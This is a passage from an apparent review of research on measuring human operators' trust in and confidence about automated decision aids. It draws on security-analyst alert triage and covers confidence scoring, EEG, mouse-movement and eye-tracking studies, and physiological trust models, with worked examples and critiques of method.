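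Accountability could raise or lower a SOC analyst's reliance on the tool. An analyst who overrides the tool and misses an attack has to defend a personal decision, while one who accepted its verdict can blame the tool, which favours acceptance. If managers hold analysts responsible for every closure regardless of the tool's advice, the safest course is to escalate. An analyst whose opinion of the tool stayed the same could therefore have an override rate of 5% under one manager and 30% under another.

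Skill affects the scores. According to the same review, people who lack expertise rely more on AI as tasks become harder. Their initial judgements are also correct less often, so their RSR is based on fewer alerts. Job titles don't reliably indicate the relevant skill. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught a larger share of malicious emails than senior analysts did, by 8 or 9 percentage points, probably because junior staff spend more of their day on reported phishing.

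Workload is the easiest of these influences to vary, but none of the security experiments above reports varying it. An experimenter could give the same analysts the same tool and two queues of equally difficult alerts, one of ten and one of sixty, and ask them to rate their trust in the tool after each. If the switch rate rose with the longer queue while the ratings stayed the same, workload would explain the increase better than trust.

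## Experiments on operators' confidence in their own judgements

Analysts' trust in a tool and their confidence in their own judgement can change separately, so an experimenter has to measure both. After a week's training on stolen-password alerts, an analyst might become more confident in their own verdicts and override the tool more often, even though their opinion of the tool hasn't changed. An experimenter who only logged overrides would see this as a loss of trust.

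### Trust relative to self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that reliance depends on trust relative to self-confidence, an idea Lee had already studied in his doctoral work. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant chose between automatic and manual control. They rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually, and Lee introduced faults to see how the ratings and choices changed.

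A fault affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. Trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the automation. A statistical model of both over time, which included each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The result held in another experiment with different faults, where the biases also matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. Because these percentages cover trust, self-confidence and bias together, they don't show how much the gap between trust and self-confidence explains by itself.

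The theory predicts that two analysts with the same trust in a triage tool can behave in opposite ways. If both rate their trust at 7 out of 10, one with a self-confidence of 5 should tend to follow the tool and one with a self-confidence of 8 should tend to override it. Nobody has shown that the gap between trust and self-confidence predicts behaviour as well in a SOC as in Lee's plant. A plant operator can see the effects of a bad manual adjustment, whereas an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out and can stay overconfident for years.

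### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Self-confidence in Lee's sense is a belief about one's ability at a task. An analyst can also be more or less sure of a single verdict, and an experimenter can check this kind of confidence against the truth. The Brier score does so by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence is the analyst's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that their verdict is right. The outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if not. The score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and an analyst who always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

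The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

Suppose two analysts each judge ten alerts and get seven right:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score | AUC |
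|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 90% six times, 60% once | 90% once, 60% twice | 0.175 | 0.76 |
| Analyst B | 90% seven times | 90% three times | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Analyst B's Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Analyst A's is (6 × 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.175. A's AUC is calculated by comparing each of the seven right verdicts with each of the three wrong ones. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 12 of these 21 pairs and the same confidence in 8. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (12 + 4) ÷ 21 = 0.76. A supervisor who rechecked only A's three 60% verdicts would find two of the three errors, but B's ratings wouldn't help the supervisor choose which verdicts to recheck.

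Neither the Brier score nor AUC is enough alone. An analyst who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have a respectable Brier score of 0.21 but an AUC of 0.5. An equally accurate analyst who reported 99% when right and 95% when wrong would have a perfect AUC but a worse Brier score of 0.27. The second analyst's ratings would still be useful after a correction like those for machine scores.

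The rarity of attacks distorts the Brier score, as it does the rate of correct decisions. An operator who closed all 102 alerts in Axelsson's example with 98% confidence would score about 0.02, close to a perfect 0, despite missing every attack. Scoring attacks and harmless alerts separately would be better.

### Confidence and behaviour during an investigation

Two master's theses from the US Air Force Institute of Technology tried to infer operators' confidence without relying on ratings, so that someone could review decisions an operator was unsure about or offer help. Borneman (2018), in *Estimating Defensive Cyber Operator Decision Confidence*, looked for signs of confidence in how people investigate. Eleven men, most new to the work, had two hours of training and later judged 30 simulated alerts. They had five tools, including a record of network traffic and a list of addresses known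 to be safe or dangerous. No tool recommended a verdict, so the experiment concerned confidence rather than trust in advice.

Participants classified each alert as a threat or a false alarm and rated their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100. After every six alerts they also ranked those six by confidence without seeing their ratings, as a check on the slider. Borneman logged every click and keystroke and tested each person's data separately:

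| Behaviour that decreased as confidence rose | Participants |
|---|---|
| Time to reach a decision | 6 of 11 |
| Number of switches between tools | 5 of 11 |
| Time spent in the tools | 2 of 11 |

Seven participants showed at least one of these patterns and four showed none. The two results for time in the tools could easily be chance, since both were only just significant and Borneman ran the test on each of eleven people. Decision time is more convincing, with p-values below 0.00001 for two participants. But participants generally got faster during the session, and practice may also have made them more confident, so the correlation doesn't establish that confidence affected speed. Borneman did not train a classifier or analyse the brain, heart and eye signals he recorded. The study therefore doesn't show how well a SOC could predict an analyst's confidence about the next alert.

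After the experiment, the expert who had written the alerts also found that changes to the tools had altered some of them, and corrected 19 of the 30. Seventeen had the wrong difficulty level and five had the wrong answer. The expert began with alerts whose confidence ratings looked odd for their difficulty, so any later agreement between difficulty and confidence is partly circular. Even after the corrections, confidence differed significantly only between the easy and the very hard alerts.

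The ratings can't be treated as probabilities either. One participant's average rating was between 42 and 47 at every level of difficulty. If he had meant a 45% chance of being right, he should have reversed his verdicts. He more likely meant "somewhat confident", one of the phrases on the slider. A Brier score would therefore be misleading, but an AUC would still work because it uses only the order of the ratings.

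### Inferring confidence from brain signals

*Confidence Inference in Defensive Cyber Operator Decision Making* (Ganitano, 2019) used a modified version of the same simulation with eight men. Ganitano recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, and tried to classify each decision as confident or not.

Participants first completed 440 trials in which they watched moving dots for 0.4 seconds and reported whether the overall motion was to the left or right, or that they didn't know. They then investigated 30 alerts for two minutes each. When prompted every 30 seconds, they chose "threat", "false alarm" or "I don't know", for a total of 120 answers per person.

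In both tasks, a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and "don't know" scored nothing. Ganitano counted every definite answer as confident and every "don't know" as not confident. This measure is crude because a definite answer gains points on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Someone who was 55% sure should therefore answer, and would count as just as confident as someone who was 99% sure.

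For each participant, Ganitano trained logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, random forest and simple neural network classifiers on the strength of the EEG signal in five frequency bands. A more complex network used the EEG signal over time instead of frequency bands. He measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of confident answers and the share of unconfident answers that a model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, as it does on AUC.

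| Model | Measure | Moving dots | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four classifiers for each person | Balanced accuracy | 0.704 | 0.641 |
| Best of the four classifiers for each person | AUC | 0.697 | 0.635 |
| Network using the signal over time | Balanced accuracy | 0.534 | 0.530 |

Ganitano found that the timing of the prompts could explain why the classifiers seemed to do better than chance on the alerts. Participants often answered "I don't know" after 30 seconds and had usually decided by the end of the two minutes. A model whose only input was which of the four prompts the person was answering beat the EEG model for five of the eight participants. Adding EEG to that model made it worse for seven participants and did not improve it for the eighth.

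Ganitano concludes that EEG can reveal confidence in simple decisions but that its value for complex ones remains unproven. The equipment sometimes malfunctioned, so noise may have hidden a real signal. The result for simple decisions also needs a further check, because the share of dots moving together varied from 10% to 80%, and clearer motion could affect both a person's confidence and their brain's response to the image. Ganitano did not compare the EEG models with one based only on how clear the motion was, although he made a similar comparison for the prompts.

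He also reports that participants were confident in 73% of their answers about alerts but right in only 48%. The gap is weak evidence of over-confidence, because he counted "I don't know" as wrong, so the second figure could never exceed the first. Of the 704 definite answers, 462 (66%) were right. That figure may also be wrong, because the answer key matches Borneman's key from before it was corrected. If the alerts were also unchanged, the key is wrong for five of the 30. Outdated difficulty levels could also explain the strange result that participants were more confident about harder alerts.

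Research on the idea has continued outside security. Sadras (2023), in *Post-stimulus encoding of decision confidence in EEG*, aims for a brain–computer interface that would automatically give people more information when they are unsure. Borneman considered physiological sensors too cumbersome for real cyber defence work and hoped behaviour alone would be enough.

### Mouse movements

Mouse movements would be much easier to record in a SOC. Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, studied them in an online experiment with 146 people. Participants decided whether tweets were too offensive to publish, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. After each decision, and before learning whether it was right, they rated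 their trust in the AI's recommendation and their confidence in their own decision.

People decided faster, moved the mouse faster on average and took a shorter path to the button when they reported more trust in the AI, and also when they reported more confidence in their own judgement. Their average trust and average confidence had a correlation of only 0.20, so the two ratings were not interchangeable. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a quick, direct movement whether someone trusts the AI or is sure of their own opinion. The delay before the mouse first moved was the best candidate for separating the two, because it was longer when confidence was low but had no significant relationship with trust.

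All these effects were small. The model for average speed explained 8% of the variance, the one for decision time 3%, and the others less than 2%. Those figures include the variance explained by age and gender, and age was a stronger predictor of average speed than either rating. Dechant and colleagues also analysed all 5,840 decisions without accounting for each person having made 40 of them, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. They advise against using mouse movements without other measures. Analysts' movements would be even harder to interpret, because an analyst spends minutes moving between logs before clicking on a verdict.

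### What a low rating can mean

Suppose an analyst closes an alert and rates their confidence at 55%. The evidence may be ambiguous, the tool may have contradicted them, or they may know little about this kind of traffic. Each calls for a different remedy: more evidence, a check of the tool, or training. A single question about confidence can't separate these, but more specific questions at different times could:

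| Source of doubt | Question | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The alert | How likely is it that this is an attack? | Before the tool's verdict appears |
| The tool | How likely is it that the tool is right about this alert? | After its verdict appears, before the outcome is known |
| Oneself | How often would you be right about alerts like this without the tool? | Between sessions, away from any particular alert |

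An answer of 50% to the question about the alert could still come from limited evidence or from inexperience. Showing the same evidence to experienced colleagues would help distinguish the two. If they are also unsure, the alert is probably ambiguous, and if they are sure and right, the analyst may need training. Another test is to ask the analyst again after they have seen more evidence. In Ganitano's experiment, much of the participants' doubt at 30 seconds had gone by two minutes, which suggests that they hadn't read enough at first.

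Asking the question about the alert both before and after the tool's verdict also shows how much weight the analyst gives the tool. If the analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 60% to 90% after the tool flags the alert, the odds have risen sixfold, from 1.5 to 9. By Bayes' theorem, that is the right increase for a tool that flags 90% of attacks and 15% of harmless alerts, because 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6. A much larger increase would suggest over-trust, and a much smaller one under-trust. The calculation assumes that the tool adds independent evidence. If the tool and the analyst rely on the same log entry, the increase should be smaller.

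Dechant and colleagues asked about confidence only after participants had seen the AI's advice, so a high rating could mean that the person had been sure all along or that the AI had reassured them. Borneman calls the timing of questions the most influential variable in a survey, and warns that repeating questions leads to fatigue. An experimenter could limit fatigue by asking the full set of questions for only a random sample of alerts.

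Confidence ratings may also depend on who sees them. An interviewee in the trade magazine Intelligent CISO argues that security teams' confidence suffers because others often blame them when something goes wrong, though the interview offers no data. If managers can read the ratings, an analyst might report 55% confidence in a verdict they are nearly certain of, to make a mistake easier to excuse.

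## Eye-tracking experiments

An analyst who knows that a manager reads their confidence ratings can adjust those ratings, but would find it much harder to control where they look all day. Eye trackers also take many readings a second without interrupting the work. Trust researchers have mostly used them to test whether people watch a system less when they trust it more. The results are mixed, and nearly all come from games, driving simulators and simulated flight tasks rather than security work.

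### What an eye tracker records

Most screen-based eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and film them. The light makes a small reflection on the front of the eye. This reflection barely moves as the eye turns, but the pupil does, so software can work out gaze direction from the distance between the two. Before the session, the person looks at a few points at known positions so the software can convert gaze directions into places on the screen.

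*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army experiment by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, used a tracker that sat under the monitor and took 150 readings a second. It was accurate to between half a degree and one degree, and one degree is about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. A tracker like this can show which panel an analyst is looking at, but not reliably which line of a log.

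Researchers turn the stream of positions into a handful of measures:

- A fixation is a short period, usually a few tenths of a second, in which the gaze stays nearly still. The quick jumps between fixations are called saccades.
- An area of interest is a part of the screen that the researcher marks out in advance, such as the panel with a tool's verdict.
- Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in an area, often given as a percentage.
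- A revisit is a return to an area after looking somewhere else.
- Pupil diameter increases with mental effort, but also when the screen gets darker.

Two people can have the same dwell times and still scan the screen very differently. Gaze transition entropy captures the difference by measuring how hard it is to predict where a person will look next. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, give the formula as

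H_t = −Σ_i P_i × Σ_j P_ij × log₂ P_ij

P_i is the probability of viewing area i, and P_ij is the probability that someone looking at area i will look at area j next. If every move is perfectly predictable, the entropy is 0. A simpler measure, stationary gaze entropy, ignores the order of looks and measures only how evenly they are spread:

H_s = −Σ_i P_i × log₂ P_i

Suppose a triage screen has three areas: the alert, the tool's verdict and the raw log. Counting only moves from one area to another, three imaginary analysts might score as follows:

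| Scanning habit | Share of looks (alert, verdict, log) | H_s | H_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always alert, verdict, log, then alert again | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 0 |
| From any area, either of the other two with equal chance | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 1 |
| Back to the alert after every look elsewhere, then verdict or log with equal chance | ½, ¼, ¼ | 1.5 | 0.5 |

After looking at the alert, the last analyst has two equally likely next looks, which gives an entropy of 1. After the verdict or the log, only one next look is possible, which gives 0. Since half of all looks are at the alert, H_t is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. If all looks last equally long, dwell time can't distinguish the first analyst from the second, but gaze transition entropy can.

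### Does trust reduce monitoring?

The usual hypothesis is that people who trust a system check it less and look at other things more. According to Kohn and colleagues, the main measures of this checking are the number and length of fixations on the automation. These measures could provide evidence of trust when an operator only watches and makes no decisions to log.

Evidence on how trust in automation relates to eye movements is still limited. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes findings as scarce, though earlier work by the same researchers had suggested that people look less at automation they trust more. Kohn and colleagues also report an inverse relationship between trust and monitoring, but found inconsistent results for measures based on the location and pattern of eye movements.

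One of the clearer positive results comes from a driving study. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) put 48 drivers in a simulated automated car with videos to watch. They used a questionnaire to divide the drivers into high-trust and low-trust groups, and the high-trust group paid more visual attention to tasks other than driving. The drivers were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how easily they get bored.

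A driver can watch the road or a video, and that choice is clearly connected to trust in the automation. In other tasks the connection is weaker. People may have to look at the automation to do their own part of the work, or their trust may vary too little to affect where they look. For example, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, report that neither trust nor visual attention changed over time. Studies also measure "monitoring" in different ways, such as total dwell time, the number of revisits or the pattern of scanning, and these need not change together.

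### Watching a teammate in a cooking game

In *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, Ries, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) used Overcooked AI, a game in which a person and a software agent prepare meals in a shared kitchen. The agent was clumsy, rigid or adaptive, and the kitchens had three levels of complexity. People gave the adaptive agent higher trust ratings, collided with it less and shared the work with it more evenly.

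With all three kinds of agent, people who looked less at the agent tended to report more trust, as the hypothesis predicts. People returned their gaze to the agent more often in complex kitchens and less often when the agent was more versatile. A complex kitchen gives a player more reasons to check where the agent is standing without making the agent less trustworthy, so a high number of revisits could be due to either a poor teammate or a complex kitchen.

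Ries and colleagues also found that blinks, revisits to the agent and the length of the gaze path helped to predict how much a player contributed to the team. *Eyes on the Game* (2024) combined gaze with people's actions and tested how well each predicted their trust, skill and intentions. If the same eye movements predict both trust and skill, a researcher who sees them change has to work out whether trust or skill changed. A new analyst's gaze might shift over their first month because they have learned to read the logs, even if their trust in the tool hasn't changed.

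Another difficulty is that some things attract the eye whether or not a person trusts them. A robot arm that suddenly moves will get a glance even from someone who trusts it completely. *Cognitive modelling of visual attention captures trust dynamics in human-robot collaboration* tries to separate such involuntary attention from looks that serve the person's goals, using a measure called the Attention Arbitration Ratio, which is derived from a model of both processes. In 49 sessions with 29 people cooking alongside a robot, the ratio was a promising predictor of both self-reported and objectively measured trust. A SOC would need some similar correction, because alert screens use colour and movement to attract attention.

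### Detecting over-trust from eye movements

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to tell from eye movements whether a person trusted a system too much or too little. In a task that resembles alert triage, participants supervised a map on which aircraft and weapons appeared and moved. When an automated agent detected a suspicious target near a protected area, it raised an alert, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

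The results come from ten people, after two were excluded for incomplete data. Each completed 30 tasks at each of four levels of reliability: 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. They knew the level before each session and filled in a trust questionnaire after every six tasks. That produced 20 questionnaires per person for 120 tasks, so Wang and colleagues needed another source of trust scores for the tasks in between. They used a model:

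estimated trust = α ÷ (α + β)

α rises by a fixed amount when the agent gets an alert right, and β rises by a different amount when it fails. In an invented example, a person who starts with α = 8 and β = 2 has an estimated trust of 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. If a success adds 1 to α, trust rises to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. If a failure adds 2 to β, trust falls to 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Wang and colleagues fitted the real amounts to the questionnaires, with a typical error of about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

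Next they compared each trust score with the agent's reliability on the same 100-point scale. A trust score below 95% of the reliability counted as under-trust, a score above 105% as over-trust, and anything in between as calibrated trust. They then trained a random forest to predict these labels from eye movements. It recognised 88% of the under-trust segments but only 51% of the over-trust segments, and classified nearly all the remaining over-trust segments as calibrated. An alarm based on it would therefore miss about half the cases of over-trust, which are the cases in which a SOC analyst is most likely to accept a wrong verdict.

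The labels are a more serious problem. Suppose a participant's trust score is 75 in every session:

| Reliability of the agent | Range that counts as calibrated | Label for a trust score of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 to 52.5 | Over-trust |
| 70% | 66.5 to 73.5 | Over-trust |
| 80% | 76 to 84 | Under-trust |
| 90% | 85.5 to 94.5 | Under-trust |

The label switches from over-trust to under-trust although the person's trust has not changed. A model could get many such labels right by detecting which session the data came from, for example because people's eyes move differently when the agent raises more false alarms. The comparison also treats a questionnaire score of 75 as equivalent to 75% reliability, the same assumption that weakened Ding and colleagues' chatbot study. Because participants knew the reliability in advance, some may have matched their answers to it.

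A second model estimated trust scores within the segments that the first had classified as calibrated. It explained 90% of the variance, but the agent's reliability was one of its inputs, and most of the trust scores it had to predict were calculated from the agent's successes and failures. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well eye movements alone would have predicted trust at this stage. If the training and test data both contained segments from the same person, the models could also have benefited from learning how that person's eyes usually move.

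Saccades and fixations were the most informative eye measures. Wang and colleagues associate frequent scanning with under-trust, and long fixations with confidence in the system or concentration on the task. This seems to contradict the usual hypothesis that long looks at a system are a sign of distrust, but Wang and colleagues' measures cover the whole screen, while the hypothesis is about the area with the automation. A model that uses whole-screen measures can't distinguish a long fixation on a suspicious aircraft from one on the agent's alert.

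### Random scanning and its rival explanation

Results on scanning patterns conflict more directly. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (2026), Yamani, Jackson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simultaneous tasks that imitates work in a cockpit. People whose eye movements were more random had higher trust based on the automation's performance, which Lee and See define as what it does and how reliably. Wang and colleagues interpret wide, restless scanning as a sign of doubt, so they would have predicted the opposite. Yamani and colleagues found no such relationship for trust based on process or purpose.

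Perhaps people who trust an automated aid don't feel they need a fixed routine for checking it, so their gaze can wander. That would explain why only performance mattered, since a checking routine guards against errors but not bad intentions. But an earlier paper by several of the same researchers suggests a competing explanation.

Cui and colleagues analysed the eye movements of students who did three tasks at once in the same battery. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, watched four gauges with help from an aid that was right 70% of the time, and changed radio frequencies when they heard instructions. The aid worked the same way throughout, and only the other two tasks changed:

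| Change | Gaze transition entropy | Stationary gaze entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to difficult tracking | 0.23 to 0.19 | 0.72 to 0.58 |
| 4 to 16 radio messages | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.58 to 0.72 |

Both measures of entropy fell when tracking got harder, because people had to keep their eyes on the circle. Both rose when messages came more often, perhaps because people kept glancing at the radio panel in anticipation. So entropy depends heavily on the task, and more work can raise or lower it.

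Someone who finds the joystick easy has attention to spare for scanning. The session probably also goes well for them, so they may think better of the aid. Entropy and trust would then be correlated without either affecting the other. An experimenter could test this by changing the aid's reliability while keeping the other tasks the same, and checking whether entropy changes with trust.

### Army aviators and the fuel panel

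Vogl and colleagues used a version of the same battery to study how control should pass between a pilot and automation. Twenty-four Army aviators each completed four ten-minute sessions in which they tracked a target, responded to warning lights, handled radio calls and managed fuel. Software estimated their workload and could take over any of these tasks. In the voluntary sessions, the software suggested a handover and the aviator decided. In the forced sessions, it took tasks over and gave them back without the aviator's approval. Half of the sessions added a panel that explained the software's decisions.

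The report treats time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of distrust. By that measure, trust was lower when handovers were forced, especially for the fuel task:

| Dwell time on the fuel task while automated | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation panel | 18.0% | 12.4% |
| With the explanation panel | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that letting pilots decide on handovers improves trust. The handover method had a clear effect in a combined analysis of all their trust measures (p = 0.002). But after they corrected for multiple tests, the only individual measure that changed significantly was dwell time on the fuel task, and only just (p = 0.049). The pilots' self-reported trust barely changed. Their average rating of the automation's performance was 3.95 out of 7 with forced handovers and 4.19 with voluntary ones, a difference that could easily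 be due to chance.

We can't tell from the experiment whether gaze or the questionnaire measured trust correctly, because the link between gaze and trust was assumed rather than tested. Pilots in the forced sessions also had a good reason to watch the fuel gauges that had little to do with the automation's quality. The software could hand the task back at any moment, and a pilot who hadn't been watching would have to take over without knowing the fuel levels. So even a pilot who fully trusted the automation's competence might watch the gauges.

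The scoring shows that a glance can be ambiguous. Vogl and colleagues counted frequent revisits to the fuel and tracking tasks as evidence of good situational awareness, or knowing what is going on. They counted long dwell times on the same tasks as evidence of distrust if the tasks were automated at the time. The same glances at the automated fuel pumps could therefore raise an aviator's score for awareness and lower it for trust.

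Pupil diameter was no better as a measure of workload. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the explanation panel made the work harder, mainly because aviators multitasked less efficiently with it. Pupils are supposed to widen with effort, yet the aviators' pupils widened by about 6% over the resting level with the panel and 9% without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

A companion study from the same laboratory, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), did not use eye tracking. It gave 17 military aviators similar tasks, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Self-reported trust did not predict how much the aviators used the automation, though 17 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload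 was high, and more likely to switch it on unprompted for the fuel and tracking tasks. If use of the automation depends mostly on workload and the type of task, gaze may depend on them too.

### Security work

None of these participants was defending a network. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that uses gaze to measure analysts' trust in an automated defence, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Chowdhury and Tanvir point out that there is little research even on how different ways of displaying confidence affect analysts' decisions.

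Researchers could also track gaze in related settings, such as a ship's bridge during satellite-navigation spoofing (in which an attacker feeds the ship a false position) or an office where people receive phishing emails. But a similar glance would mean something different in each setting. An officer who turns from the satellite position to the radar may have begun to doubt an automated system, though that system is the attacker's target and not a defence. Someone who studies the sender's address in an email is deciding whether to trust the sender, and their gaze could reflect trust in automation only if a filter or an assistant has given its own verdict on the email.

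Wang and colleagues' map experiment, in which people accepted or rejected alerts from an agent that was sometimes wrong, is therefore still the closest to triage. But in a SOC, the evidence is spread across several windows of text, and an analyst may spend minutes on one alert.

### An alert screen for measuring gaze

Gaze is informative only if people look at a particular place for a particular purpose. Kohn and colleagues note that eye tracking suits tasks in which the automation, or the work it does, has its own area of the screen, and that a glance there is evidence about trust only when trust in the automation is relevant at that moment. Many alert screens would fail the first condition. If the tool's verdict is a red label in the same row as the laptop's name and the time of the alert, the analyst can't read the row without looking at the verdict, and a tracker accurate to a centimetre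 can't show which item they read.

A better experimental screen would show the alert's facts on the left, the raw log in the middle and the tool's verdict on the right, with gaps of at least two centimetres between them. The tool's explanation would have its own area below the verdict, because someone can study the explanation at length without looking at any independent evidence.

The areas should also stay the same size and contain about the same amount of text from one alert to the next. A verdict with three paragraphs of explanation will get more dwell time than one with a single line, whatever the analyst thinks of the tool. If pupil diameter is being measured, brightness should be constant. Vogl and colleagues recorded half of their resting baseline with each display for this reason. If windows scroll or overlap, the software has to track what was visible at each moment. Wang and colleagues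 left at least five seconds between alerts so that few pop-ups would overlap.

The possible range of gaze transition entropy depends on how the researcher divides the screen into areas. If the researcher counts only moves between areas, the maximum is 1 bit with three areas and log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, with six. Splitting the log panel in two would make an analyst seem to scan more randomly, so scores from different tools or SOCs are not comparable unless their screens have the same areas.

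The timing of log views matters as much as the screen layout. An analyst who opens the log before seeing the verdict is investigating the alert, but one who returns to it afterwards may be checking the tool. Showing the verdict only after the analyst has first looked at the evidence would help researchers distinguish the two, but it would also make the task less like ordinary triage.

A different solution is to give the person and the machine separate work. Dechant, Lukashova-Sanz and Wahl (2023), in *In the user's eyes we find trust*, propose a virtual-reality game set in a sweet factory, where a player and a robot arm each remove spoiled sweets from one half of a box. The player can't reach the robot's half or correct its mistakes, so a player who looks there is very likely monitoring the robot. The robot fails in 20% of trials in one condition and 70% in the other. The researchers expect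 players with low trust to look at the robot longer and to switch more often between the two halves. The paper describes a planned study and reports no results.

A SOC could copy this arrangement by having an analyst work through one queue of alerts while the tool closed alerts from another queue at the side of the screen. Watching the tool's queue would take time from the analyst's own work, so the analyst would face a choice like the one Zhang and colleagues' drivers had between the road and a video. This suits a tool that acts by itself better than one that advises on every alert, because the analyst has to look at an adviser's output anyway.

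### Four reasons for a long look

If the tool marks an alert as harmless and the analyst then spends 40 seconds reading the raw log, they may distrust the verdict. They may also find the log hard to understand, or be interested in an unusual technique it contains. Or the SOC may train its staff to read the log for at least one minute in every three, whatever the tool concludes, to stay in practice.

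The gaze experiments give some support to each of the first three explanations. In Ries and colleagues' kitchen task, players looked less at agents they trusted, which fits distrust as a reason to look. They also looked back at the agent more often when the kitchen was complex. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, drivers paid more attention to variety shows than to the news, a difference that distrust doesn't plausibly explain. On training, Dechant and colleagues cite research in several fields in which gaze paths distinguished experts from novices.

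Random assignment could separate these reasons. An experimenter might show the same alert to three groups: one without a verdict, one with a verdict from a tool that has been right 98% of the time, and one with the same verdict from a tool that has been right 70% of the time. The groups might spend an average of 30, 12 and 24 seconds on the log, respectively. The alert's difficulty, how interesting it is and the analysts' training would be the same in all three groups, apart from chance, so they couldn't explain the 12-second difference between the two tools. The experimenter could also ask the analysts about trust to check that it differed between the groups.

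The weaker tool is wrong three times in ten, so analysts whose trust is well calibrated should check it more closely. Those extra 12 seconds therefore wouldn't mean that the analysts trusted it too little. The experimenter would have to look for over-trust among analysts who spent the same 12 seconds on both tools.

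## Models that infer trust from several signals

Gaze alone can't show why an analyst spends a long time on a log, and skin and heart signals are ambiguous too. Researchers therefore combine several signals in one model, hoping to separate trust from everything else that affects those signals. They have built these models mostly for work with drones, robots and satellite images, and none of the experiments below involved a security task.

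Such models could help because sensors keep recording when trust changes too fast to ask about, and when an operator makes no decisions to log. Stites and colleagues add that asking people to rate their trust makes them conscious of it, which sensors avoid. A live estimate of trust could also trigger a response, such as reminding an operator who trusts the tool too much of its weaknesses. In *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications*, Faruqe, Watkins and Medsker (2020) suggested adding brain and skin sensors to call-centre workers' headsets and wristbands, to alert workers and their supervisors when experienced staff began to doubt the computer's information.

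### How to build a trust model

A SOC that wanted such a model for its triage tool would go through these steps:

1. Record the signals. Analysts work through alerts while a wristband measures heart rate and skin conductance, an eye tracker follows their gaze and software logs their clicks. All the clocks have to agree, or a glance could end up matched to the wrong alert.
2. Cut the recordings into time windows of, say, 45 seconds.
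3. Compute features for each window, such as average heart rate, number of looks at the tool's verdict and share of verdicts accepted. Resting heart rate differs between people for reasons unrelated to trust, so researchers usually subtract each person's resting value.
4. Attach a trust label, the value that the model will learn to reproduce. Usually the analyst moves a slider at the end of each window.
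5. Select features. A common method, the lasso, penalises large weights in the model so that the weights of unhelpful features shrink to zero.
6. Fit the model. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels.
7. Test the model on data that played no part in steps 5 and 6. Among a thousand features of pure noise, a few will match any set of labels by luck, so selecting features with the test data included makes a useless model look good.

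The usual score for the last step is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared distances of the labels from their average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the average label has an R² of 0. Some researchers write Q² when they calculate R² on unseen data.

"Unseen" data can come from people the model already knows or from people it has never encountered, and predicting trust is much easier in the first case. Suppose one analyst rates a tool 0.75 and 0.85 on two occasions, and another rates it 0.35 and 0.45. A model that only identifies the analyst, and always predicts 0.80 for the first and 0.40 for the second, is off by 0.05 each time. Its R² is 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.17, or 0.94, although it can't detect any change in either person's trust. It would also have no basis for predicting the trust of a third analyst who joined the team.

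### Twelve people and a satellite monitor

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) used an unusually large set of sensors. Twelve people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Every 30 seconds it gave two verdicts, each either "troops" or "no troops". Participants could ignore a verdict or open it to see three pieces of evidence and the system's stated confidence, then agree or disagree. This is a lot like alert triage. A second task, choosing places on a map for the satellites to photograph, competed for their attention.

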